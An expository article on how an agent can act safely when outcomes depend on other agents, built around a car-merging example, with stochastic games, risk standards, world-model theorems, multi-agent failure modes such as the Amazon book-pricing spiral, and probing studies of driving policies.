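# Safe action under uncertainty about other agents: why an agent must predict what others will do

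## How outcomes depend on other agents' actions

Game theory, robotics and artificial intelligence all study how to act safely under uncertainty about other agents. The problem arises wherever several decision-makers act in one environment and none of them controls the result alone, such as cars on a motorway, players at a poker table or robots in a warehouse. A driver who changes lanes carefully can still collide with another car, because the safety of the lane change depends partly on what the other driver does. How much an agent must know about the others before it can act safely is partly a mathematical question.

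An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses what to do, such as a person, a robot or a program. The state describes the environment at one moment in enough detail to determine what can happen next and how likely it is. On a road, this includes the positions and speeds of all the cars. An action is something an agent can choose to do in that state. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. A joint action is the combination of all the agents' actions when they act at the same moment.

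"Opponent" here means any other agent whose actions affect the outcome, including partners and strangers as well as rivals. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) traces this usage to early work on competitive games such as chess, after which researchers kept the phrase "opponent modelling" for modelling any agent.

### The stochastic game

The simplest theory of sequential choice has one agent. In a Markov decision process, the standard model behind reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error), the agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action, and the agent receives a reward or penalty. Other agents can appear in this model only as parts of the environment whose behaviour never changes. Littman called this a "solipsistic view" in his 1994 paper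 *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*.

A stochastic game, or Markov game, lifts that restriction. Shapley introduced the idea in *Stochastic Games* (1953) for players who choose simultaneously and independently in each round. The current state and all the chosen actions then determine the probabilities of the next state. In *Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System*, Zhu and Lin (2025) define the game by five items: the agents, the states, the joint actions, a transition function, and a reward function for each agent. The transition function, T(s′ | s, a, b), matters most here. It gives the probability that the next state is s′ when the current state is s, the agent takes action a, and its opponents take the combination of actions b. If there is only one agent, b drops out and the game becomes a Markov decision process. *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria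 with Limited Agents* (2011) points out that a stochastic game with only one state is a matrix game, a single-round game written as a table, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Littman's test case, a toy version of soccer, shows how the result of one player's action depends on the other's action. Two players stand on a four-by-five grid, and each picks one of five moves (north, south, east, west or stand still). The program then executes the two moves in random order. A player who tries to enter the other's square stays put and, if carrying the ball, loses it to the other player. Moving south may therefore bring a player closer to the goal or give the ball away, depending on where the other player chose to be.

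### The transition that one agent faces

Suppose one agent has to plan, and each of its opponents follows some policy. Write π(b | s) for the probability that those policies together produce the combination b in state s. Now take one of the agent's actions, a, and one combination b. Everyone moves at once, so the opponents' choice at that moment cannot depend on a, and b occurs with probability π(b | s). If b does occur, s′ follows with probability T(s′ | s, a, b). Multiplying the two gives the probability that both things happen. The opponents will play exactly one combination, so adding up these products over all the combinations gives the full probability of reaching s′:

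P(s′ | s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a, b) × π(b | s), where the sum runs over every b.

When an agent takes action a, the probability of each next state is a weighted sum of the transition function T over the other agents' possible joint actions, with each joint action weighted by its probability. The agent's expected reward or cost is the same sum with the reward function in place of T. Zhu and Lin observe that an agent that knows its opponents' policies faces an ordinary single-agent decision process, in which the opponents' behaviour is treated as noise in the transition probabilities. With ten opponents who each have five actions, the sum has 9,765,625 terms.

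Only one of the formula's two terms, T, belongs to the environment. If an opponent adopts a new policy, π changes and so does P, even though the road, the cards or the grid stay the same. Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this point about learning agents, whose policies change constantly. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that an agent that keeps its own policy can see its average results improve or collapse solely because other agents change theirs.

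One-agent theory applies in full when the opponents' policies are fixed, although the best policy still depends on what those opponents do. *Policy Evaluation and Seeking for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Best Response* (2020) restates the classical result that some policy with one definite action for each state is then as good as any other. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) likewise concludes that single-agent learning algorithms suffice when the opponents are not learning.

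In Littman's soccer experiments, one policy's win rate varied widely with its opponent, although the rules of the game stayed the same. The policy came from a standard one-agent learning algorithm that had practised against a player moving at random. It won 99.4% of its completed games against a random player, but only 26.1% against a hand-built player with simple rules for scoring and blocking. Littman then froze the policy and trained a challenger specifically to beat it, and the policy won none of 5,500 games. Littman attributes this last result largely to the learning algorithm, which produces deterministic policies, and in this game every deterministic attack has a perfect defence. The drop to 26.1% is perhaps more instructive, because it occurred when the policy merely met a player unlike the one it had trained against.

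### The merge example

A car on a slip road can merge now or wait. A driver in the lane it would enter can yield or keep going. Waiting has a loss of 5 whatever the other driver does. Merging has a loss of 0 if the other driver yields and 100 if the other driver keeps going, because the cars then collide.

Let p be the probability that the other driver yields. By the formula above, merging leads to a completed merge with probability p and to a collision with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is 0 × p + 100 × (1 − p). Merging is cheaper on average than waiting when

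100 × (1 − p) < 5, which means p > 0.95.

Merging and waiting have the same expected loss when the probability that the other driver yields is 0.95. If the driver yields 99 times in 100, the expected loss from merging is 1. If the driver yields 60 times in 100, it is 40, eight times the loss from waiting. The car, its speed and the width of the gap can be the same in both cases.

The threshold of 0.95 is 1 minus the ratio of the loss from waiting to the loss from a collision. If the loss from a collision is 1,000, the threshold rises to 0.995. Real collisions are surely worse than twenty short waits, so a realistic threshold would be much closer to 1.

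Suppose the car must cross two lanes in one movement, with a driver in each lane who yields with probability 0.97. If the drivers decide independently, both yield with probability 0.97 × 0.97, or about 0.941, and waiting is the better choice. If they always do the same thing, perhaps because both react to the same brake lights ahead, both yield with probability 0.97 and merging is better. The forecast for each driver is the same in both cases, so separate forecasts are not enough to decide whether to merge. Albrecht and Stone list independence among the assumptions that distinguish modelling methods.

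An agent needs to predict what others will do even when their interests don't conflict. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) uses the Stag Hunt to show how partners can miss an outcome that both prefer. Each hunter gets 1 if both hunt the stag, but a hunter who goes after it alone gets −1.2. Hunting hare yields 0 whatever the other hunter does. Both prefer to hunt the stag together, but hunting it is better on average than hunting hare only if the partner joins with probability above 6/11, or about 0.55. The same need for prediction arises in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each would rather the other swerved. With the paper's payoffs, driving straight is better on average than swerving if the other driver swerves with probability above one half.

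The example takes p as given. In practice the agent has to derive p, for instance from a belief, which is a probability distribution over the kinds of driver it may be facing.

### Three standards of safe choice

So far the car has compared how bad each action's outcomes are on average. People who build robots disagree about whether this is the right definition of "safe". Three standards recur in the literature, and they can give different answers for the same p.

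**Lowest expected cost.** The agent weights the cost of each outcome by its probability and takes the action with the lowest average cost. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, describe this as by far the most common approach in robotics, but they doubt that it suits dangerous settings, because few passengers would be satisfied with a car that avoids crashing only on average. An engineer can make such an agent more careful by raising the penalty for a collision, as in the step from 100 to 1,000 above, but Majumdar and Pavone warn that this easily turns into "cost function hacking". Even with a strict limit on expected cost, individual runs can exceed the limit, as *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states of its own definition of safety.

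An agent can cap the probability of harm by ruling out every action whose probability of harm exceeds some small number δ, then choosing the remaining action that best serves its goal. Engineers call this cap a chance constraint. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a whole run, so the probability that the state stays inside a safe set at every step must be at least 1 − δ. If a trip contains ten merges with equal, independent risks, a cap of 1% for the trip leaves about 0.1% for each merge, so the other driver must yield with a probability of roughly 0.999 every time.

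Mestres and colleagues also point out that a cap of this kind is not equivalent to a limit on expected cumulative cost. Suppose each step in an unsafe state has a cost of 1. Limiting the expected cost to 0.01 also limits the probability of ever being unsafe to 0.01, but the reverse is not true. A run that becomes unsafe with probability 0.01 and then stays unsafe for 50 steps meets the cap but has an expected cost of 0.5. Majumdar and Pavone make the related objection that a chance constraint ignores how severe the harm is once it passes the threshold, so a scraped door and a fatal crash both count as one collision. They accept the constraint where harm is a yes-or-no event but find it unsuitable where severity varies widely.

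An agent that wants a guarantee for the worst case compares actions by their worst outcomes over everything its opponents might do. Littman describes the same principle for whole policies, with each evaluated against "the opponent that makes it look the worst". If merging can lead to a loss of 100 and waiting to a loss of at most 5, the car waits. It keeps waiting however courteous the other driver is, as long as that driver might not yield. Majumdar and Pavone object that a car whose goal is never to crash "would never leave the garage". Worst-case reasoning nevertheless has a long history, especially in chess programs, and *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) lists worst-case guarantees among the early approaches to safe learning, alongside limits on the probability of failure.

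Applied to the merge example, with a cap of 1% on the probability of a collision, the standards give these choices:

| Probability that the driver yields | Expected cost of merging | Lowest expected cost | Cap of 1% on collisions | Worst-case guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | wait | wait | wait |
| 0.97 | 3 | merge | wait | wait |
| 0.995 | 0.5 | merge | merge | wait |

The cap matters here only because it is below 5%. If it were 5% or higher, any merge with a lower expected cost than waiting would satisfy it, and the car would make the same choice as it would using expected cost alone. The worst-case column is the same in every row because, to fill it in, the car needs only a list of what the other driver could do, not an estimate of how likely each action is.

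## The argument that safe action requires prediction

In the merge example, the car needs either the probability that the other driver yields or a list of what that driver could do. The argument that safe action requires prediction generalises this observation to any agent that acts among others. It has four premises:

1. To choose safely, an agent must anticipate the states that each of its possible actions could lead to.
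2. When other agents are acting too, those states depend on what the others do.
3. An agent that places no restriction on what the others will do cannot narrow down those states enough to tell a safe action from an unsafe one.
4. A restriction on what the others will do is a prediction about them.

It follows that an agent among others cannot choose safely without some prediction of them.

Werner (2025) argues in *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence* that one agent's action never fully determines the next state, because every agent's choice helps determine it. Werner holds that only knowledge of the other agents' intentions or plans can reduce the resulting uncertainty. Dafoe and colleagues are more cautious. They write that agents in any setting benefit from predicting the consequences of their actions, and that predicting other agents "also helps" when outcomes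 depend on several agents.

The merge example suggests that prediction can help without being necessary for safe action. Suppose the other driver yields with probability 0.97. A car that always waits loses 5 each time. A car that knows the probability merges and loses 3 on average. A car that knew in advance what the driver would do each time would wait only when it had to, and would lose 0.15 on average. Prediction lowers the average loss, but if a loss of 5 counts as safe, the car that always waits seems to act safely without it.

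### What counts as a prediction

The simplest prediction is a single forecast, such as "the driver will yield". It gives the most likely action but not its probability. The forecast is the same for a driver who yields 99 times in 100 and for one who yields 60 times in 100, so a car that treats it as certain merges in both cases.

A probability distribution over the other driver's actions gives the car the probability that the driver will yield. The car may not need a precise value, because its choice depends only on whether that probability is above the threshold of 0.95. A rough estimate is enough if the driver yields half the time, but if the driver yields 94 or 96 times in 100, even a fairly careful estimate could lead to the wrong choice.

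An agent can also consider a set of possibilities without assigning them probabilities. Werner, for example, represents uncertainty about another agent's plans as the set of strategies that other agent may be following. New information removes strategies from the set, and the uncertainty is gone when only one is left. A strategy covers every situation, so the set also describes how the other agent might behave later.

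Werner then adds probabilities and measures the remaining uncertainty by its entropy, −Σ p log p. A driver who yields with probability 0.97 leaves about 0.19 bits of uncertainty, compared with 1 bit for a driver who is equally likely to yield or not. But the amount of uncertainty is a poor guide to whether an action is safe, because a driver who yields with probability 0.03 also leaves about 0.19 bits, and the car should merge in front of the driver who usually yields and wait for the one who rarely does.

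If any restriction on what others might do counts as a prediction, then so does the set of everything physically possible. Physics already limits what a driver can do, since no car can stop instantly from motorway speed. On this definition, the argument that safe action requires prediction holds but claims very little, because anyone who understands cars knows such limits. The more interesting claim is that an agent needs a narrower set than the physically possible one, and worst-case planning tries to do without it.

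### When an agent needs no prediction

In some environments, the other agents' actions don't affect the next state, as when two warehouse robots work in separate, walled-off cells. The transition function T(s′ | s, a, b) then has the same value for every combination b of the others' actions, so it comes outside the sum in the transition formula, and the remaining probabilities π(b | s) add up to 1. The probability of each next state therefore depends only on the current state and the agent's own action.

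An agent's best action may not depend on what others do, even when the outcome does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs that Dafoe and colleagues use, a player who defects gets 1.5 instead of 1 if the other player cooperates, and 0 instead of −0.5 if the other player defects. Defecting is better in both cases, so a player who plays one round and cares only about its own payoff can choose without predicting what the other will do.

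This is a counterexample to the argument, which needs a narrower conclusion: an agent needs to predict others when its best action depends on theirs. Merging meets that condition, because the car should merge if the other driver yields and wait otherwise.

Werner's logic of ability makes a related distinction. An agent can achieve a goal in the strict sense if it has a strategy that succeeds no matter what the others do, and in a weaker, "coordinative" sense if it has a strategy that succeeds given what it knows of the others' intentions. In Werner's example, Henry can meet Sue because he knows that she will be at a chess match at ten the next morning. Sue would rather avoid him, but she cannot plan to do so because she does not know his intentions. An agent that can stay safe in the strict sense does not need to know anyone else's plans.

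Stopping may look like an action that is always safe in this strict sense. Werner points out, however, that doing nothing is itself one of an agent's options, and that the next state is settled only once every agent has made some choice. A stopped car can still be hit. The merge example assumes that waiting has a loss of 5 whatever the other driver does, which ignores anyone coming up behind on the slip road. Suppose a following driver fails to stop with probability q, that this collision adds a loss of 100, and that merging avoids it. The expected loss from waiting is then 5 + 100q, and merging is better on average when

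100 × (1 − p) < 5 + 100q, which means p > 0.95 − q.

If q is 0.02, the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.93. A car that treats waiting as safe already relies on a prediction that q is close to zero.

### Learners that seem to predict nothing

Model-free reinforcement learning raises a harder objection. A model-free learner adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it receives, without building a model that forecasts the next state or other agents' actions. Such a program might learn to merge well in real traffic, and it is not obvious where its predictions would be. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed more generally that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can arise without internal representations (as recounted in *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025).

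Dafoe and colleagues account for such learners by allowing predictions to be implicit. A program predicts explicitly if it searches through possible futures or has a separate opponent model. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* defines an opponent model as a function from the available data, such as the history of play, to an estimate of the opponents' policies. Evolution and model-free learning produce implicit predictions because they adapt a strategy to the strategies it is played against.

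Their example is tit-for-tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Cooperating first helps if the other player is likely to reciprocate, and answering defection with defection helps if it deters further defection. A game theorist might choose tit-for-tat for these reasons, while natural selection could produce it without any reasoning. In both cases, its success depends on other players responding in the expected way.

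This reply risks becoming true by definition. If all well-adapted behaviour counts as implicit prediction, no successful agent could be a counterexample. Richens and colleagues raise a similar complaint about the "good regulator" theorem, a 1970 result by Conant and Ashby that is supposed to show that anything able to control a system must be a model of it. The "model" in that theorem can be a policy that takes the same action in every state. The stricter test Richens and colleagues apply is whether someone could work out the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's policy alone.

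### How to extract a model from a policy

Each agent in the theorem is given a goal to achieve. A basic goal is to reach a given state or take a given action, either now, at the next step or eventually. Several basic goals in a row form a sequence, and the number of goals in the sequence is its depth. A composite goal is a set of sequences, and the agent achieves it by completing any one of them. An agent is competent up to depth n, with failure rate δ, if its chance of achieving each goal up to that depth is at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have. With δ = 0.1, the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent.

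Richens and colleagues assume that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its transition probabilities never change, and that an agent can get from any state to any other. They also assume that the agent sees the whole state and follows a deterministic policy. They assume nothing about how the agent works inside or how anyone trained it. Under these conditions, for any depth n greater than 1, the policy determines an estimate of every transition probability P, and the error of that estimate is at most

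√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The estimate improves as the agent becomes more reliable or handles longer goals.

The proof infers a transition's probability from how the agent bets on it. Suppose that merging were a transition in an environment of this kind, and that the agent had a composite goal: to merge 100 times, returning to the slip road after each attempt, with either at most r successes or more than r. The agent must commit to one alternative at the start, and an optimal agent chooses the more likely one. If each merge succeeds with probability 0.97, it chooses "more than r" for every r up to 96, and "at most r" from 97 onwards. It switches at the median number of successes, 97, and dividing that by 100 gives the probability. A less reliable agent may switch slightly too early or too late, so its switch only confines the median to a range.

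Repeating this procedure for every combination of state, action and next state extracts the whole model. The procedure uses only the agent's choices, so it works even when nobody can inspect the agent's internal workings. The agent also doesn't need to be competent at every goal of depth n for the theorem to hold, because roughly n of these either-or goals are enough for each transition.

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on increasingly long records of random behaviour. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition in any useful form. Even so, the average error of the extracted probabilities fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agent's average shortfall from the best possible success rate was at most 4%. This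 suggests that the result does not depend strictly on its assumptions, at least in a small environment with no other agents.

### Where the theorem is weakest for safety

A small error can still be large compared with the probability of a rare event. Suppose a merge ends in a collision with probability 0.01, the agent's failure rate is 0.1 and n is 101. The bound on the error is about 0.015, so the extracted estimate could be anywhere from 0 to 0.025. If a collision has a loss of 1,000, merging has an expected loss of 10 and the car should wait, but a car that relied on an estimate of 0 would merge. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a positive failure rate or a limited depth may not have to learn low-probability transitions.

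The theorem does not cover irreversible harm. It assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, but no series of actions leads from a fatal crash back to the slip road. The proof depends on this assumption because the agent in it attempts the same action many times.

The requirement to predict also doesn't extend to short-sighted agents. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals that it must achieve at the next step, its policy gives no information about the transition probabilities. A single merge is close to such a goal, so the proof that agents need a predictive model may not apply to it.

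*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) shows that one would also need to observe the agent's choices at different odds. In its setup, the agent chooses between betting on an event and taking a lottery with known odds, and an experimenter repeats the choice with different odds. Merging is similar, because a car that merges is in effect betting that the driver yields with probability above 0.95. A single choice shows only whether the car has bet on a probability above or below 0.95. If an experimenter gradually raised the loss from waiting from 0 to 100, a car that always chose correctly would start to merge once that loss passed 3, which would reveal that the probability is 0.97.

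Nayebi's result requires good performance only on average, and it allows the agent to act at random. If the agent makes no mistakes on bets at ten evenly spaced odds, the probabilities recovered from its choices have a root-mean-square error of at most 0.05. A single bet at even odds is not enough in general to identify the probabilities, even if the agent chooses perfectly.

Richens and colleagues also note that their proof shows only that the agent's policy encodes a model, and that the agent may not plan with it. Determining whether a trained driving system relies on forecasts of other cars requires experiments on its internal activity.

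### Random policies and hidden states

Many agents that act among others break two of the theorem's assumptions. A poker player, for instance, chooses some actions at random and cannot see the other players' cards. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops both assumptions.

An agent with a random policy may choose each side of a bet some of the time, so Cifuentes looks for the point at which one side becomes the more frequent choice. This works only if the failure rate δ is below one half, because an agent that tosses a fair coin between two incompatible alternatives succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent, yet its choices contain no information. When δ is below one half, the error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, although the estimates are worse than for deterministic agents. Randomising therefore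 makes an agent's knowledge harder to extract, but a sufficiently capable agent must still have that knowledge.

Cifuentes also simplifies the bets. "At most r successes in 100 attempts" covers an enormous number of possible sequences, whereas Cifuentes needs only pairs such as "the next r merges all succeed" and "the next merge fails". If merges succeed with probability 0.97, the run of successes is more likely than the single failure up to r = 115 and less likely from r = 116, so the point at which the agent switches bets again reveals the probability. For deterministic agents, the error with these simpler goals falls faster, in proportion to (log n)/n.

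The extension to hidden states is less impressive than it sounds. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes admits this is counterintuitive, but it follows from how the goals are defined. They set no time limit, so after its first choice the agent can do as well as possible by moving at random until the right state and action happen to come up. They also refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without knowing it.

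Cifuentes notes that a penalty for delay might make the result false, and that an agent whose goals refer only to its own observations might not need the true probabilities. A driver must merge within seconds and can judge the outcome only by what they see, so the extension gives limited support to claims about traffic.

### What an agent learns among fixed opponents

These theorems concern one agent in an environment, so applying them to several agents is an inference. That inference is strongest when the other agents' policies are fixed and depend only on the current state, because the agent then faces an ordinary one-agent environment with constant transition probabilities P. If that environment meets the theorems' other conditions and the agent is competent at enough goals, its policy must encode an approximation to P. A model-free car that could handle many different tasks in the same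 traffic would therefore have learned, in effect, how often merging succeeds among those drivers.

A car that has learned P, the probability that a merge succeeds, might still have no information about the drivers themselves, because P also depends on the physics of the road. Suppose that on one road a merge succeeds only when the other driver yields, which happens 97 times in 100. On a second road the other driver never yields, but the car gets up to speed in time to fit in ahead 97 times in 100. P is 0.97 on both roads. If a new driver who never yields replaces the old one on each road, every merge on the first road will end in a collision, while merges on the second will succeed as often as before. A car that has learned only that P is 0.97 cannot distinguish the two roads.

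Holeček and Lisý (2026) make this point in *NashDreamer* about programs that deliberately learn a model of a game, though they don't refer to the theorem of Richens and colleagues. A program that cannot see its opponent's actions learns how the world works against that particular opponent. They call the result a "joint-system model" rather than a model of the environment. They add that a strong opponent will choose the actions for which the model is most wrong.

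A small test used rock-paper-scissors with the rewards doubled whenever at least one player chose paper. A model that received both players' actions learned the payoffs perfectly. When the model received only one player's action, its error rose during training and ended higher than at its random starting point. Seeing both actions also means the agent needs few examples, because ordinary rock-paper-scissors has only nine joint actions and a table of the game needs one example of each. The agent could keep using that table against a new opponent.

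If the opponents are learning too, P keeps changing and the theorem's assumption of constant probabilities fails. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* calls this problem "policy drift": the agent's data come from a changing combination of policies, so a long record may no longer describe how the opponents behave. If an opponent is also trying to predict the agent, a correct forecast may not exist.

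Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that performs well under a large set of shifts in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data. Richens and colleagues later concluded that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. A change in an opponent's policy seems to be this kind of environmental shift. If so, an agent that performed well through many such changes would need to represent how the opponent affects the outcome, although neither paper draws this conclusion about opponents.

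Nayebi's theorem about memory allows a similar inference. If two histories end in the same observation but call for opposite bets, an agent whose memory doesn't distinguish them must do badly on at least one. For example, two drivers' cars may look identical at the moment of merging, even though a few seconds earlier one driver let another car in and the other closed a gap. If that difference reliably shows who will yield, a merging car that chooses well with both drivers must have retained it.

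Nayebi adds that such requirements cover only the distinctions that an agent's tasks test. A car that has encountered only courteous drivers can have an excellent merging record even if it cannot recognise an aggressive driver.

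## Failures of agents that leave others out of their model

An agent that leaves other agents out of its model of the environment, or models them very simply, can do well until they behave in a way it never learned to expect. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) describes two common simplifications. An agent may treat what others do as random noise, or it may assume that none of them is an adversary.

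Both mistakes can occur in the merge example. Suppose nine drivers in ten always yield and the tenth yields only 70% of the time. The average probability of yielding is then 0.97, so a car that treats drivers as noise always merges and loses 3 on average. A car that could tell the two groups apart would wait for the drivers who might not yield and lose only 0.5 on average. Now suppose one driver wants a collision, perhaps to make an insurance claim, and closes the gap whenever another car starts to merge. The figure of 0.97 came from ordinary traffic and does not predict what this driver will do.

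Manheim describes a multi-agent failure as one in which an agent that can do well in some situations harms its own results because of what other agents do, even if nobody intends the harm. He thinks such failures are partly unavoidable, because any model of other agents must leave a great deal out. For example, two players in Texas Hold'em without betting face about 2.8 × 10¹² possible deals. Limited betting raises the number of situations to about 10¹⁸, roughly as many as four players would face without betting. Each player must also work out what the other's bets reveal and whether they are meant to deceive.

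Manheim also argues from Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem that an agent's control of a system must be imperfect if the system is more complex than the agent's model of it. This is weaker support, because the theorem requires little of a model and imperfect control can still be safe enough.

### Accidental steering

In accidental steering, several agents change a system in ways that at least one of them did not anticipate, and together they push it into a state where their usual methods backfire. Manheim's example is overfishing. Each fishing community can see its local stock, but the whole fish population collapses when the total catch across all regions passes some threshold.

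Manheim's threshold model reduces this to a few lines. Each agent chooses how much to contribute and judges its success by that amount alone. All the agents share a goal, which rises with the total contribution X up to a threshold and falls sharply beyond it. With a starting value of 20 and a threshold of 10, the goal is

20 + X if X is at most 10, and 20 − X if X is above 10.

When four agents each add 3, the total is 12, so the goal is worth 20 − 12 = 8. It would have been worth 30 at a total of 10, and 20 even if all four had done nothing.

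An agent cannot learn this from experience below the threshold. Between 0 and 10, every extra unit raises the goal by exactly 1, so the agent would conclude that more is always better.

An agent that could predict the others would do better. If the other three add 9 between them, the fourth should add 1. If they add 6, it should add 4. Suppose the fourth agent can add either 1 or 3, and thinks the others will add 9 with probability p and 6 otherwise. Adding 3 gives 8 in the first case and 29 in the second, while adding 1 gives 30 and 27. Adding 3 is better on average only if

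8p + 29(1 − p) > 30p + 27(1 − p), which means p < 1/12.

As with merging, a small chance of an expensive outcome outweighs a large chance of a modest gain.

However, predicting what the others will do doesn't help an agent that doesn't know where the threshold is. Manheim notes that people often discover such limits only when something breaks. The agents in this model therefore fail because they don't know enough about each other or the environment. They could also avoid the collapse through restraint. If each stopped at 2, the total would be 8 and the goal would be worth 28, although whoever set that limit would need to know roughly how many agents there were.

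### Coordination failures and adversaries

Caution can also go wrong. If each of the four agents expects the other three to add 9, then each adds only 1, so the total is 4 and the goal is worth 24. They avoid the collapse but miss an outcome they would all prefer.

Manheim calls it a coordination failure when agents clash even though their goals are compatible. Manheim models this with agents that bid for shares of a fixed resource and then spend their remaining money on using it. Suppose two research groups each have 10 units of money and receive shares in proportion to their bids. If both bid 1, each gets half the resource and has 9 left to use it. If both bid 6, each still gets half but has only 4 left. Manheim compares this to scientists who put so much effort into winning grants that their research suffers, even when they would all benefit from each other's results.

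In adversarial optimization, an opponent exploits gaps in a victim's model by finding situations where the victim's measurements are least reliable and steering the victim towards them. For example, a buyer might choose whichever item has the highest measured quality. An honest seller offers one item with a true quality of 10 and an accurate measurement. A dishonest seller offers 20 items, each with a true quality of 5, whose measurements have random errors with a standard deviation of 5. The highest of those 20 measurements will be about 14 on average, so the buyer usually ends up with an item of quality 5.

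The errors average out to zero across all the items, but not among the items the buyer chooses, and the dishonest seller relies on this. A buyer who treats the errors as ordinary noise will wrongly think them harmless. Manheim gives real examples from finance, where traders make trades to lure others into buying or selling, and from chess, where programs learn which openings an opponent plays worst. People have beaten strong Go programs in a similar way, by steering games into unusual positions.

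### Two programs that priced a book in the millions

Manheim also cites the Amazon prices of *The Making of a Fly*, a book on developmental biology that the biologist Michael Eisen blogged about in April 2011. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54, but the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*.

Eisen followed the prices and worked out the rule behind them, which The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011) quotes. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of a seller called bordeebook. Several hours later, bordeebook raised its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. If bordeebook's price at the start of a round is B, then

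profnath's new price = 0.9983 × B

bordeebook's new price = 1.270589 × 0.9983 × B ≈ 1.2684 × B.

After n rounds, bordeebook's price is B × 1.2684ⁿ, where B is its starting price. Because 1.2684 is greater than 1, the price rises by more each round and eventually passes any limit. At one round a day, it doubles about every three days. Ten rounds raise a price of $2,198,177.95 to about $23.7 million, which matches the actual peak of $23,698,655.93 on April 18. The next day, profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. Under the same rule, bordeebook's price would have reached its peak again in about 51 days.

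Each rule made some sense by itself. Profnath apparently wanted to be slightly cheaper than its competitor. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own a copy and needed a margin to buy one if a customer ordered it. The large markup made prices rise quickly, but a much smaller one would eventually have had the same effect. With profnath's multiplier at 0.9983, any markup above about 0.17% makes the product of the two multipliers greater than 1, so prices keep rising. If the product is below 1, both prices shrink towards zero, and they hold steady only if it is exactly 1.

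Each program used the other's current price but did not account for how that price would change in response to its own. The same kind of omission also affects much more sophisticated forecasts. A program that predicted the response could have stopped the spiral, as could one with a maximum price of $500 and no model of its opponent. Eisen's diagnosis, quoted in Black Gate's *Why Amazon Lists Books For Over $20 Million*, was that the programs had no "built-in sanity check" on their prices.

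### What driving policies predict about other cars

We can see what the two pricing rules leave out by reading them, but a neural network that drives a car has no such rules to read. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked inside three driving models for forecasts of other cars. The first learned by imitating recorded human driving, and the second by reinforcement learning in a simulator. The third, SMART, is an existing model that predicts the paths of many vehicles at once.

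The data came from Waymo, the self-driving car company, which has published more than 400,000 nine-second recordings of traffic. For the first two models, Jeon and colleagues left out scenes with traffic lights and overpasses, which their simulator could not handle properly, and kept about 90,000. They trained the imitation policy on up to 80,000 scenes and the reinforcement-learning policy on up to 10,000. When each was trained on its largest set of scenes, the imitation policy had a 7.3% collision rate with other vehicles in unfamiliar scenes, compared with 2.3% for the reinforcement-learning policy.

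Jeon and colleagues used linear probes to see what the networks had learned about other cars. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a piece of information from weighted sums of a network's internal activity. Here the probes had to predict which of 64 grid squares a car would occupy one, two, three or four seconds later. The researchers trained similar probes on the raw inputs, so the difference in performance shows how much the network's own processing adds.

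The imitation policy encoded only a little about other cars' future positions. Accuracy was measured by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false identifications. For positions one second ahead, the policy's advantage over the raw inputs rose from 0.02 after 100 training scenes to 0.07 after 10,000, then levelled off. The overall score for other cars stayed below 0.1, compared with more than 0.5 for the policy's own car.

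Safer driving did not always come with better forecasts. As the number of training scenes grew from 1,000 to 10,000, the reinforcement-learning policy's collision rate fell from 6.0% to 2.3%, but its advantage over the raw inputs in forecasting traffic four seconds ahead fell from 0.068 to slightly below zero. The policy may still have been looking ahead, since a linear probe can miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form, and traffic in the simulator may have become easier to forecast from the raw inputs. Still, the result counts against any simple claim that a policy becomes safer by encoding more about where other cars are going.

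Jeon and colleagues then removed surrounding vehicles at random from 10,000 scenes. When all the other vehicles were gone, the policies left the road more often and made less progress towards their goals, even though an empty road should be easier to drive on. More training data reduced the effect. The policies seem to have used other cars partly as cues for their own driving, perhaps because the recordings contain so few empty roads. They failed by relying on the wrong information about other agents, rather than by leaving them out.

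The near-collision analysis suggests a more dangerous weakness. In episodes that ended in a collision, Jeon and colleagues checked when the network's activity began giving unusual weight to the area where the other vehicle would be. In the imitation policy, this signal stayed weak and spread out until the last second before impact, when a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres. The reinforcement-learning policy showed a similar pattern, though in far fewer collisions. Because the analysis covers only collisions, it cannot show how early the signal appears when a policy avoids one.

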